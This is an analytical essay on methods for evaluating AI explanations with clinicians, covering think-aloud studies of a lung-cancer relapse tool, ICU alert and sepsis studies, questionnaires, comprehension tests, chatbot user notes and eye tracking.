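The system came from CLARIFY, a European research project on what happens to people after cancer treatment. Its developers used the records of 1,348 patients with early-stage lung cancer, and the model was right for 68% of the 200 patients they held back for testing. Beside each relapse score, the system showed an example-based explanation, made up of a few earlier patients whom the team called "influential" and details such as their treatment, other illnesses and smoking.

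On a video call, the oncologists looked at still pictures of the planned screen for two patients. For the first patient, a straightforward case, they saw the relapse score alone and then with the explanation. For the second, more complex patient, they saw the score and explanation together from the start. They did not have to choose a treatment or a follow-up date, or estimate the risk themselves before seeing the score. The sessions took 13 to 18 minutes.

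### Practising on a pair of shoes

Anjara and colleagues followed Ericsson and Simon's rules more closely than most researchers who study AI explanations. Each oncologist first did two practice tasks, one of which was to say aloud what she had thought while choosing her shoes that morning. The researchers then explained that they wanted to hear thoughts, such as "It is raining outside, so I should not wear white shoes", and not an analysis of those thoughts, such as saying that one had decided on brown shoes because the rain would not mark them. The second remark also contains a reason, but it justifies a choice already made instead of being a step in making it.

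The oncologists were already wearing their shoes, so the exercise had them practise retrospective reporting. Counting the windows in a friend's home would have been better practice for speaking while thinking.

The researcher introduced the score, and later the explanation, each time with the neutral prompt "Can you tell me what you are thinking?" The oncologists therefore chose for themselves which details to complain about. But because they had nothing to decide, they mostly gave opinions about the system, such as "The idea is very good". Ericsson and Simon's theory concerns what people think while they work on a task, so it offers less support for opinions about a picture.

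### Five themes

The researchers grouped the remarks into five themes:

- Concept/execution gap: The oncologists liked the idea of predicting relapse but doubted that this version could do it well enough to help them.
- Manifestation of process: They could not see what the system had done to reach its score. One thought the table merely repeated "information about the patient that I already know".
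- Perception of credibility: A score alone did not convince most of them, and the similar patients did not always help. One oncologist rejected the comparison in the complex case because the patients had received different surgery and treatment.
- Perception of utility: They found the score clear, but the system as a whole too general to guide treatment. Some thought it would be more useful for research.
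- Frozen vs. dynamic: They wanted to change the patient's details or treatment and see how the risk changed.

Anjara and colleagues expected doctors to judge the system by how credible and useful it seemed, and they write that the results confirmed this. The confirmation is weak because they then named two themes after these ideas. The wish for a dynamic system is more convincing as a discovery, because nothing in the prompts suggested it.

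Granting this wish would also be risky, because a model that predicts relapse from past records does not necessarily show what a treatment would do. Doctors tend to give chemotherapy to patients at higher risk, so switching chemotherapy on in the model could even raise the predicted risk. The developers would need a model designed to estimate the effects of treatment.

Other complaints were about the data. One oncologist said that listing "cardiopathy" was "just like saying nothing", since it could mean a serious heart problem or a well-controlled one. Some mushroom experts had likewise declined to interpret charts whose data they thought worthless.

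### How two patients came to look like the whole sample

Only three of the ten oncologists understood the example-based explanation. They could read on the screen that the score drew on more than 1,000 lung cancer patients, but the screen showed only two or three of them. One oncologist asked whether the system had compared the patient with "the 2 other patients here or a bigger group of patients", and added that a small sample would make prediction very difficult. Another wanted the conclusion to come from the overall population, "not just two".

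They were right that a relapse score based on two patients would deserve no trust, and were wrong only about where the score came from. A clearer screen might have removed this objection, but more accurate predictions would not have.

The developers' wording makes it easy to mistake the example patients for the only ones behind the prediction. *An Artificial Intelligence-Based Tool for Data Analysis and Prognosis in Cancer Patients*, the project's account of the finished tool, describes the examples as earlier patients with similar profiles "that influence the prediction". A doctor who hears that two patients influenced a score has little reason to think that a thousand others did too. A heading such as "Two of the 1,348 patients behind this score" might have prevented the confusion.

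Anjara and colleagues do not report how many oncologists misread the explanation in this way, and the oncologist who asked about a bigger group was unsure rather than mistaken. Asking everyone at the end how many patients the score was based on would have shown how many misread it.

### The yes-or-no answers

After thinking aloud, the oncologists answered five questions with two options each, such as "confusing or not confusing". They also said whether they would use the system and recommend it.

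| Answer | Oncologists, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Confused or misled once the explanation appeared | 7 |
| Overwhelmed | 5 |
| Thought something was missing | 4 |
| Found the system useful in its current form | 4 |
| Could not see it fitting into their working day | 6 |
| Would recommend it to a colleague | 3 |

Four of the six who could not see it fitting into their day said they would use it after changes.

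The oncologists' answers to the questions don't always match what they said aloud. In the published quotations, at least five oncologists asked for something the system lacked, but only four answered that something was missing. One oncologist who had complained of "too much information" answered that they were not overwhelmed. Perhaps this doctor could cope with the details but saw no use for them. The questions also concerned the system as a whole, so anyone who found the score clear but the similar patients confusing had to give one answer for both.

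The paper states that the people who felt overwhelmed still thought the system was missing something. Five people felt overwhelmed but only four thought something was missing, so the claim can be true of at most four of the five.

### How far ten oncologists can take the argument

If the ten oncologists had been a random sample, the 95% interval would be about 40% to 89% for the share of oncologists whom the explanation would confuse, and about 11% to 60% for the share who would recommend the system. The real uncertainty is greater because all ten worked in the same department and met regularly, so they may have discussed the system between sessions. The researchers invited 20 oncologists, but only 11 took part, and one of those was excluded for having helped develop the model. Still, the study gave the developers enough reason to redesign the explanation, because one that confuses even 40%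 of its readers needs to change.

After six sessions, the team decided that they had reached saturation, the point at which further sessions bring up nothing new. Six sessions are weak evidence that they had heard every important problem. If a share p of doctors hold some view, and all of them mention it, the chance of hearing it at least once in n sessions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of doctors who hold the view | Heard within 6 sessions | Heard within 10 sessions |
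|---|---|---|
| One in two | 98% | 99.9% |
| One in four | 82% | 94% |
| One in ten | 47% | 65% |

Six sessions were therefore enough to hear common complaints, but would more likely than not miss a view held by one doctor in ten. The team would have needed 29 sessions for a 95% chance of hearing it. Such a view could matter a great deal if, for example, one doctor in ten mistook the 61% for the chance of staying free of cancer. The researchers also declared saturation after discussing their first impressions, before they had transcribed or coded the recordings.

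They completed the remaining four sessions anyway, and a total of ten is not small for this field. *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (2026), for example, tested a dementia-screening system in think-aloud sessions with five clinicians (three primary care physicians and two neurologists).

Language is a further problem. Eight of the oncologists answered in English, although they mainly worked in Spanish, and the CLARIFY project manager translated what the other two said. The eight had to read a new screen, think aloud and find English words at the same time, which may have cut some remarks short.

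Some of the paper's authors had built the system. Doctors may be polite about a project that their own hospital helps to lead, so their criticism is more believable than their praise. In *Evaluating the Prototype of a Clinical Decision Support System in Primary Care* (Köhler, Holtz and colleagues, 2025), researchers from outside the development team ran and analysed the sessions, which avoided part of this problem. But all five general practitioners in that study had helped to draw up the system's requirements, and Anjara and colleagues excluded a participant for a similar reason.

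Anjara and colleagues conclude that thinking aloud produced more useful information than months of earlier meetings about what the system should do. Those meetings involved only two oncologists, who were listing features for a system that did not yet exist. Showing a screen to ten people and asking them ordinary interview questions might have been just as informative as having them think aloud.

### When two explanations of an alert disagree

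Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, used such interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The clinicians saw a prototype that warned up to eight hours ahead that a patient might deteriorate. Two methods each listed the three main factors behind the same warning. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but the second method left it out. For the other patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

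This disagreement did not trouble the clinicians much, provided the warning was accurate. Six of them said they cared more about accurate predictions than accurate explanations. One nurse would take a warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great" and work out what was wrong with the patient.

They were probably more relaxed than the oncologists because they could act on a warning by going to look at the patient. Twelve of the 14 said that an explanation should prompt such a review, alongside everything else they knew about the patient. An oncologist has no equally quick way to check a prediction that cancer will return, and so needs more help deciding whether to believe it.

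However, both warnings in the study were correct. On a ward, clinicians don't know in advance which warnings are correct, and they might use the explanation to decide. The study can't show whether a contradictory explanation would help them recognise a false alarm or lead them to ignore a real one. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter less as clinicians get used to a system. But they interviewed each person only once, and the decision-support tools these clinicians had used did not involve AI, so this conclusion is a forecast.

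The researchers emailed their preliminary findings to the participants, eight of whom replied, and revised the findings in response. Anjara and colleagues do not report a similar step. Checking findings with participants can correct an opinion that the researchers misunderstood. It would help less when a doctor misread the screen, because a doctor who has since learned what the screen meant may not remember the mistake.

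### Doctors who have to choose a treatment

A more realistic task can show whether an explanation affects what doctors do. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked 25 doctors training in intensive care to plan four hours of treatment for each of four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The cases came from real hospital records. Each doctor had a working AI display for three of the patients, which they could consult at any point, and no AI for the fourth.

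One patient, whom the researchers called Richard, had probably built up too much fluid. All the AI displays for his case mentioned diuretics, drugs that make the body shed fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw one of these displays, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those prescribed them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive.

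In one example from the transcripts, a doctor planned to give Richard no fluids and to stop one of the two drugs supporting his blood pressure. When the doctor entered this plan into the AI display, it had too few similar patients to make a prediction. The doctor tried other options and saw that diuretics were associated with lower predicted mortality. The doctor prescribed them, despite finding this "bold" for a patient on blood-pressure drugs, and then decided to keep both of those drugs. The gap in the data, which a doctor could not have found by looking at a still picture of the display, had helped to change the original plan.

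The comparison without AI also means researchers don't have to rely on what doctors say about their own motives. According to the appendix of *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, some doctors thought the AI had influenced their decisions about Richard and others didn't, but they showed the same pattern of considering diuretics after seeing them mentioned.

An explanation also affected decisions about another patient, Deborah. One display listed her unusual features, including a history of heart valve disease, although her latest scan showed none. Four of the five doctors who saw this display looked for further evidence, concluded that the old problem had resolved, and judged that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre. A list of the features she shared with similar patients did not visibly influence any doctor, though doctors may have read it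 without commenting.

These results do not show that the AI improved treatment. Deborah's original doctors gave her more than a litre of fluid, but there is no record that Richard's gave him diuretics, and nobody knows which plan would have been best. The researchers also told participants to "explain to me how you are reasoning", the kind of talk that the practice with the shoes was meant to discourage. This may have made the doctors reason more carefully than usual, though it would have done so both with and without AI. When the doctors wanted more tests, the researcher asked what they would recommend without them, whereas in practice doctors often give a little fluid and see how the patient responds.

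Having to use a system can also reveal burdens that are easy to overlook in a picture of it. One oncologist wanted a calculator for entering a patient's age, tumour and stage. The general practitioners in the study by Köhler and colleagues had to enter a whole case, adapted from a published report, into a prototype, and found typing in medication and laboratory values too slow. The developers had not yet connected the AI, so the practitioners saw stored sample diagnoses, and the sessions revealed more about data entry than about trust in the system.

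Longer tasks produce more material to code, and the amount varies more from person to person. In *Clinical decision support system for child and adolescent mental health services*, sessions lasted from nine minutes to an hour and 33 minutes, and the researchers analysed 2,155 sentences.

Thinking aloud is still useful when a study has a working system and real cases. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), 16 kidney and obstetrics staff assessed past patients with and without a system that their hospitals already use. The researchers deliberately included some wrong predictions. Participants felt more confident with the system but were about as accurate as without it. Senior staff clicked on more of its features, and the researchers interpret this, with support from interviews, as challenging the AI's reasoning.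 But without a record of what people were thinking as they clicked, it is hard to tell whether they were challenging the AI or looking for a missing laboratory value.

For the relapse system, researchers could combine these approaches by using past patients whose outcomes they already know. Oncologists would think aloud while estimating each patient's risk and choosing a follow-up date. They would then see the score, followed by the similar patients, and could revise their decisions after each. Some of the scores should be badly wrong, so that if an oncologist objects that the "influential" patients had different surgery, researchers can check whether that was a good reason to reject a bad prediction.

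## What spoken reports add to questionnaires, tests and usage records

Some oncologists in the study by Anjara and colleagues gave yes-or-no answers that did not match what they had just said aloud. Researchers who collect only questionnaires miss such mismatches. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, gave ten clinicians a questionnaire about three kinds of explanation and had two of them think aloud while filling it in, so readers can see what the speech added.

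### Ten clinicians rate three explanations

The AI predicted whether patients who had come to a hospital in Pavia, Italy, with COVID-19 needed a bed or could go home. Five specialists in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine from the same hospital took part. After a training video, each of them judged ten patients and saw three explanations for each one:

- SHAP listed the patient's features in order of importance and showed which way each pushed the prediction.
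- AraucanaXAI drew a small decision tree based on similar cases, which the clinician could follow from one condition to the next.
- A Bayesian network showed how features change one another's probabilities. This was a separate predictive model, whereas SHAP and AraucanaXAI both explained a more complex one.

The clinicians rated each explanation from 1 to 6 on how "intuitively understandable" they found it and how much it helped them decide. They then said whether they agreed with the prediction and which explanation suited the case best. One specialist from each field judged every patient, so 50 patients produced 100 sets of answers.

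SHAP received the highest ratings on both questions, and the Bayesian network received the lowest. The infectious disease specialists chose SHAP as the best explanation 72% of the time. The emergency specialists chose SHAP 44% of the time and AraucanaXAI 36%. (The paper describes these as percentages of clinicians, but with five people in each group they must be percentages of the 50 choices.) Two clinicians who rated the same patient's explanations seldom gave similar ratings. None of the five pairs reached a kappa of 0.4, even on a version that gives credit for near misses.

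Two of the 50 AraucanaXAI trees gave a different answer from the model they were supposed to explain. A clinician could have given such a tree the top rating for understandability, because that rating doesn't measure whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

On average, the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although half of the predictions were wrong. They therefore disagreed with about 14 in every 100. Even if all 14 were wrong, the clinicians still accepted about 36 of the 50 wrong predictions, or 72%.

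Bergomi and colleagues see this as a sign of overreliance, but the questionnaire can't establish that. The clinicians didn't give their own answer before seeing the prediction, so some may have agreed because they already thought the same. A prediction also counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had decided during the pandemic, and another competent doctor might have decided differently. Because the clinicians saw all three explanations before answering, nobody can tell which, if any, persuaded them.

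### What two interviews added

One clinician from each specialty completed the questionnaire while thinking aloud in Italian at their usual workplace. A researcher trained in cognitive psychology intervened only after about ten seconds of silence. The team used the timed transcripts to measure how long each clinician spent on each explanation. Both clinicians averaged 17 seconds on SHAP, between 20 and 30 on the Bayesian network and more than 30 on AraucanaXAI.

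Bergomi and colleagues treat time as a measure of mental effort, which would fit SHAP's high ratings, but the clinicians' remarks show that other factors can affect it. The emergency specialist liked AraucanaXAI because its trees resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use, so he may have spent longer on them partly because he had more to say. The clinicians often skipped the Bayesian network because they could not make sense of it, which lowered its average time.

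The flowchart remark also suggests why the emergency specialists were divided between SHAP and AraucanaXAI. The infectious disease specialist complained instead that she could not see the patient face to face. In the questionnaire, a doctor with this complaint might only have given a low rating for how much the explanation helped her decide, and the developers might then have tried to improve a chart that was not the problem.

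The emergency specialist spent longer reading the patient's data when the prediction was wrong, while his colleague spent about the same time on every patient. The interviews suggested that the wrongly predicted patients were much harder to classify. Both clinicians still agreed with nine of their ten predictions, so each accepted at least four of the five wrong ones. If those patients were borderline cases, accepting the prediction was a less serious mistake than the 86% suggests. The questionnaire had no question about how difficult each case was.

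The extra reading time is weak evidence that the emergency specialist sensed the AI's errors. The researchers always showed the five correct predictions first so that early errors wouldn't turn clinicians against the AI. The specialist may therefore have slowed down because he was tired or because the later patients were harder.

Two interviews can show that a reaction exists and suggest what to ask other clinicians. They can't show how emergency and infectious disease specialists differ, especially since one of this pair was positive about AI and the other was sceptical. They will also miss many reactions. If a quarter of clinicians would voice some complaint, the chance of hearing it in at least one of two interviews is only 44%. The times are uncertain because they include talking, and Bergomi and colleagues recommend timing a separate group that works in silence. The paper summarises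 the remarks instead of quoting them, so readers can't check the interpretation against the clinicians' words.

### What satisfaction and trust questionnaires measure

Bergomi and colleagues adapted their two rating questions from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues introduced in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) and presented again in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). The scale has eight statements, which people rate from 1 to 5. They cover whether the person understands the explanation, whether it is satisfying, detailed enough and complete, whether it shows them how to use the system and is useful for their goals, and whether it shows how accurate the system is and when to trust it.

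Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how well people feel they understand the system. Their satisfaction scale is therefore a reasonable way to find out whether an explanation leaves people feeling lost, but someone who has confidently misread a chart can get a high score.

The original evidence for the scale was also modest. Eight students and junior researchers rated good explanations of things such as cruise control, along with deliberately bad ones that were thin and contained errors and irrelevant details. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The published scale has a maximum of 40, so the volunteers must have used another version. Telling a good explanation from a crude one is also easier than noticing that a fluent one is misleading. In the food study by Buçinca and colleagues, most people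 preferred the explanation that left them worse at catching the AI's errors.

Hoffman and colleagues also recommend a trust scale that covers, among other things, whether the system is predictable, safe to rely on and better than a novice. One statement reads "I can count on it to be correct all the time." Anyone who understands that an AI makes errors should disagree, so a good explanation of an imperfect system could lower its score. Hoffman and colleagues advise researchers to measure trust repeatedly, because it changes with experience, and note that people can rightly trust a system for one task and mistrust it for another. A single total at the end of a session doesn't show how trust changed over time or differed between tasks.

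Researchers still use such questionnaires. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) combined the satisfaction scale with another trust questionnaire that scores trust and distrust separately. The two scores correlated at −0.6, so distrust was not simply the absence of trust.

### Why trust is not reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. People may trust a system because it agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have no alternative. In the hospital study, the two clinicians who had expressed scepticism about AI each agreed with 90% of the predictions, while the three familiar with AI agreed with 70% to 80%.

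How often people follow the AI doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately either, since they should follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Ten of the 22 experiments measured relative AI reliance, and nine measured relative self-reliance. Both measures require the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer for each case.

Relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

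Relative self-reliance = right answers the person kept / cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

In the income and biography study by Chen and colleagues, people who saw feature weights kept 13 of the 31 correct first answers that the AI contradicted, a relative self-reliance of 42%. With similar cases, they kept 24 of 38, or 63%. The hospital study did not record first answers, so neither measure can be calculated for it.

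These measures show what people did with advice but not why. In Chen and colleagues' study, only the transcripts showed why participants had given up right answers. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review also collected ratings of, for example, trust or confidence, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings don't necessarily show whether someone relies on an AI appropriately.

### Testing what people take from an explanation

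A researcher can test understanding more directly by asking questions with right answers. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, did this online with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The AI classified people as having a high or low risk of a chronic disease. Participants saw four types of explanation:

- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall;
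- a map showing how the prediction for one person changed with two features;
- a counterfactual, which named a change that would have led to a low-risk prediction;
- the model itself, as a decision tree or an equation with a table of weights.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One statement was about something the explanation showed, while the other went beyond it and so always had "cannot infer" as the correct answer. For example, the importance chart showed how much a feature mattered but not in which direction, so it did not show whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk.

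| | Right about what it shows | Right that it doesn't say |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures come from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. Random guessing among three answers would have been right a third of the time, so people did worse than chance on three of the four explanations. Those who drew an unsupported conclusion from the importance chart were also more confident than those who recognised that the answer wasn't in the chart.

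Xuan and colleagues conclude that easily understood explanations are more likely to mislead. The map and the importance chart fit this conclusion, since people found them easy to understand and readily overinterpreted them. But people overinterpreted the model itself nearly as often, although they found it hard to understand. The clearest difference is that they overinterpreted counterfactuals least. With only four types of explanation, this is weak evidence that ease of understanding causes overinterpretation.

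Some participants may have answered "true" from general knowledge rather than by misreading the chart, since many people know that a high body mass index is a risk factor for diabetes. They may also have assumed that every question had a definite answer. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" 1.9 times in eight questions, when it was correct four times. Having a few participants think aloud could help separate these explanations. Someone who says "well, everyone knows weight matters" is relying on general knowledge, while someone who says "BMI's the longest bar, so it pushes the risk up" has misread the chart.

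### Scale, cost and unforeseen misreadings

A comprehension test is much better than think-aloud for estimating how common a misreading is. If a fifth of 200 people misread a chart, the 95% interval for the true share is about 15% to 26%. If two out of ten people misread it, the interval is about 6% to 51%.

The test is also cheap to repeat. Xuan and colleagues paid each participant £2.75 for about 13 minutes, or roughly £550 in total before any platform fees, and software could mark the answers. Paying participants for ten think-aloud sessions costs less, unless they are specialists, but someone has to run, transcribe and code each session. Hoffman and colleagues say that thinking aloud yields rich information about how people understand a system, but they give this labour as its main weakness. Language models can now do some of the coding, which reduces the difference in cost.

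Most of the work in such a test is writing the questions. Xuan et al. tried theirs out on 12 colleagues and then 15 online participants. Question writers have to guess what readers might get wrong. The developers of the relapse system would probably not have thought to ask whether doctors believed the score was based on only the two patients on the screen. After hearing oncologists wonder about this, they could add the statement "This score is based only on the patients shown" to a test and give it to 200 doctors.

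Both methods may make people read more carefully than they otherwise would. Spillner and colleagues, whose participants often skipped the explanations, ask how researchers could test understanding without making people pay more attention. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by asking about the explanations only after people have made all their decisions, but by then people may have forgotten what they read.

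Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method, because people can operate a system well while misunderstanding it. They suggest studying understanding in detail with 10 to 12 people. If those who understand the system better also perform better, later studies can measure performance alone. That would save work, but a new explanation could let people perform well without understanding the system, as when they get the AI's answer by adding up the bars in the explanation.

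### Notes written during chatbot conversations

Chatbot companies have records of billions of messages, which show what people asked and whether they carried on, but not what they thought of the answers. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to chat with one of 20 language models about everyday tasks they chose themselves. Participants could click a button below each message to add a private note, explaining why they had written their own messages or how they reacted to the chatbot's. The dataset contains 10,174 notes on 2,155 conversations.

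The researchers found about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the notes but only 450 in the messages from the same conversations. Dissatisfied users mostly carried on with the same task, much as satisfied users did, so a company that treated continued use as a sign of satisfaction would often be wrong.

Three frontier models tried to guess the notes from the conversation, and another model scored the guesses for similarity from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means partial overlap. The guesses averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions. For reactions, the models could usually also see the user's next message. Newer models may do better. The scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well another person would guess, because someone may have several reasons for sending a message and write down only one. Still, they are a reason to ask the user instead of relying on a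 model's guess.

The notes also helped models predict users' next messages, raising the average similarity between predicted and actual messages from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100. This suggests that the notes contain information about what users were thinking. However, participants could write notes at any time, so they may have written some after sending the message those notes helped predict. Every note has a timestamp, so the researchers could exclude these notes and check whether the improvement remains.

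*ThoughtTrace* describes these notes as thoughts, but they differ from think-aloud reports because participants wrote them after reading a whole answer and deciding whether it deserved a comment. Each note was a sentence, usually of fewer than 20 words. Someone thinking aloud might say "hm, forty dollars, that can't be right, oh, per person" while reading. When writing notes, the same person would probably type "good price breakdown" or skip the comment.

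The instructions also asked participants to give reasons and to say where and why they were satisfied. In Ericsson and Simon's theory, this is Level 3 verbalization. The instructions also told participants that the researchers would evaluate the quality of their notes. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people who expect to write such notes may adopt clearer or more extreme opinions because these are easier to express, so they call the notes "thoughts-as-reported".

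Notes are most useful when researchers need to study many people doing their own tasks, as in a trial of a new explanation format over several weeks. Researchers could learn from the notes that users often find an explanation irrelevant, but could seldom tell which sentence users misread.

### Where people look

Eye tracking follows people's attention without asking them to speak. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used it in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, partly because thinking aloud can change how doctors approach a task. They had 19 intensive care doctors treat a mannequin and then showed them an AI's recommended drug doses with four explanations side by side.

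The doctors' ratings of how useful an explanation was did not correlate with how often they looked at it. The explanation that showed examples from the AI's training data received the lowest rating, 1.4 out of 4, yet the doctors looked at it about six times as much as chance would predict for its size, the highest ratio of any explanation. They may have found it confusing, or studied it carefully and decided it was no help. Gaze data can't distinguish these possibilities, and with only 19 doctors, the study could also have missed a real correlation.

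Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 people with clinical training to look for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Half of them could open a card describing what to check and where. When the AI was wrong, this half looked back and forth between the AI's answer and the X-ray more often than the other half. Because the card described where to look, they may have done some of this extra looking just to follow its directions. The eye-tracking recordings don't show what they concluded from what they saw.

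Thinking aloud could fill that gap, but it may also change where people look. *Data evaluation processes of different-sized datasets* (2026), a study of how people read diagrams of data, accounts for this by having each group do one task with eye tracking alone and another with eye tracking and thinking aloud. Nobody appears to have tried this with AI explanations. The same design could help explain why the doctors kept looking at the training examples. Their remarks could show their reasons, and the silent task could show whether they looked as much when they weren't asked to talk.

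### Choosing an instrument

| Instrument | Questions it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | Do people feel that they understand the explanation, and do they like it? | Whether they have understood it |
| Trust questionnaire | How confident are people in the system, and does this change over time? | Whether they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong |
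| Decisions before and after advice | How often do people accept wrong advice or reject right advice? | Why they did so |
| Comprehension test | How common is a misreading that researchers already suspect? | Misreadings that nobody thought to ask about |
| Conversation log | What do people ask, and do they carry on? | What they thought of the answers |
| Typed notes | Why did people send a message, and what did they think of the reply? | How they read the reply, and what they didn't think worth noting |
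| Eye tracking | What did people look at, for how long and in what order? | What they took it to mean |
| Think-aloud | What did people take a chart or sentence to mean, and what raised or settled a doubt? | How common this is, and whether they would have read it the same way in silence |
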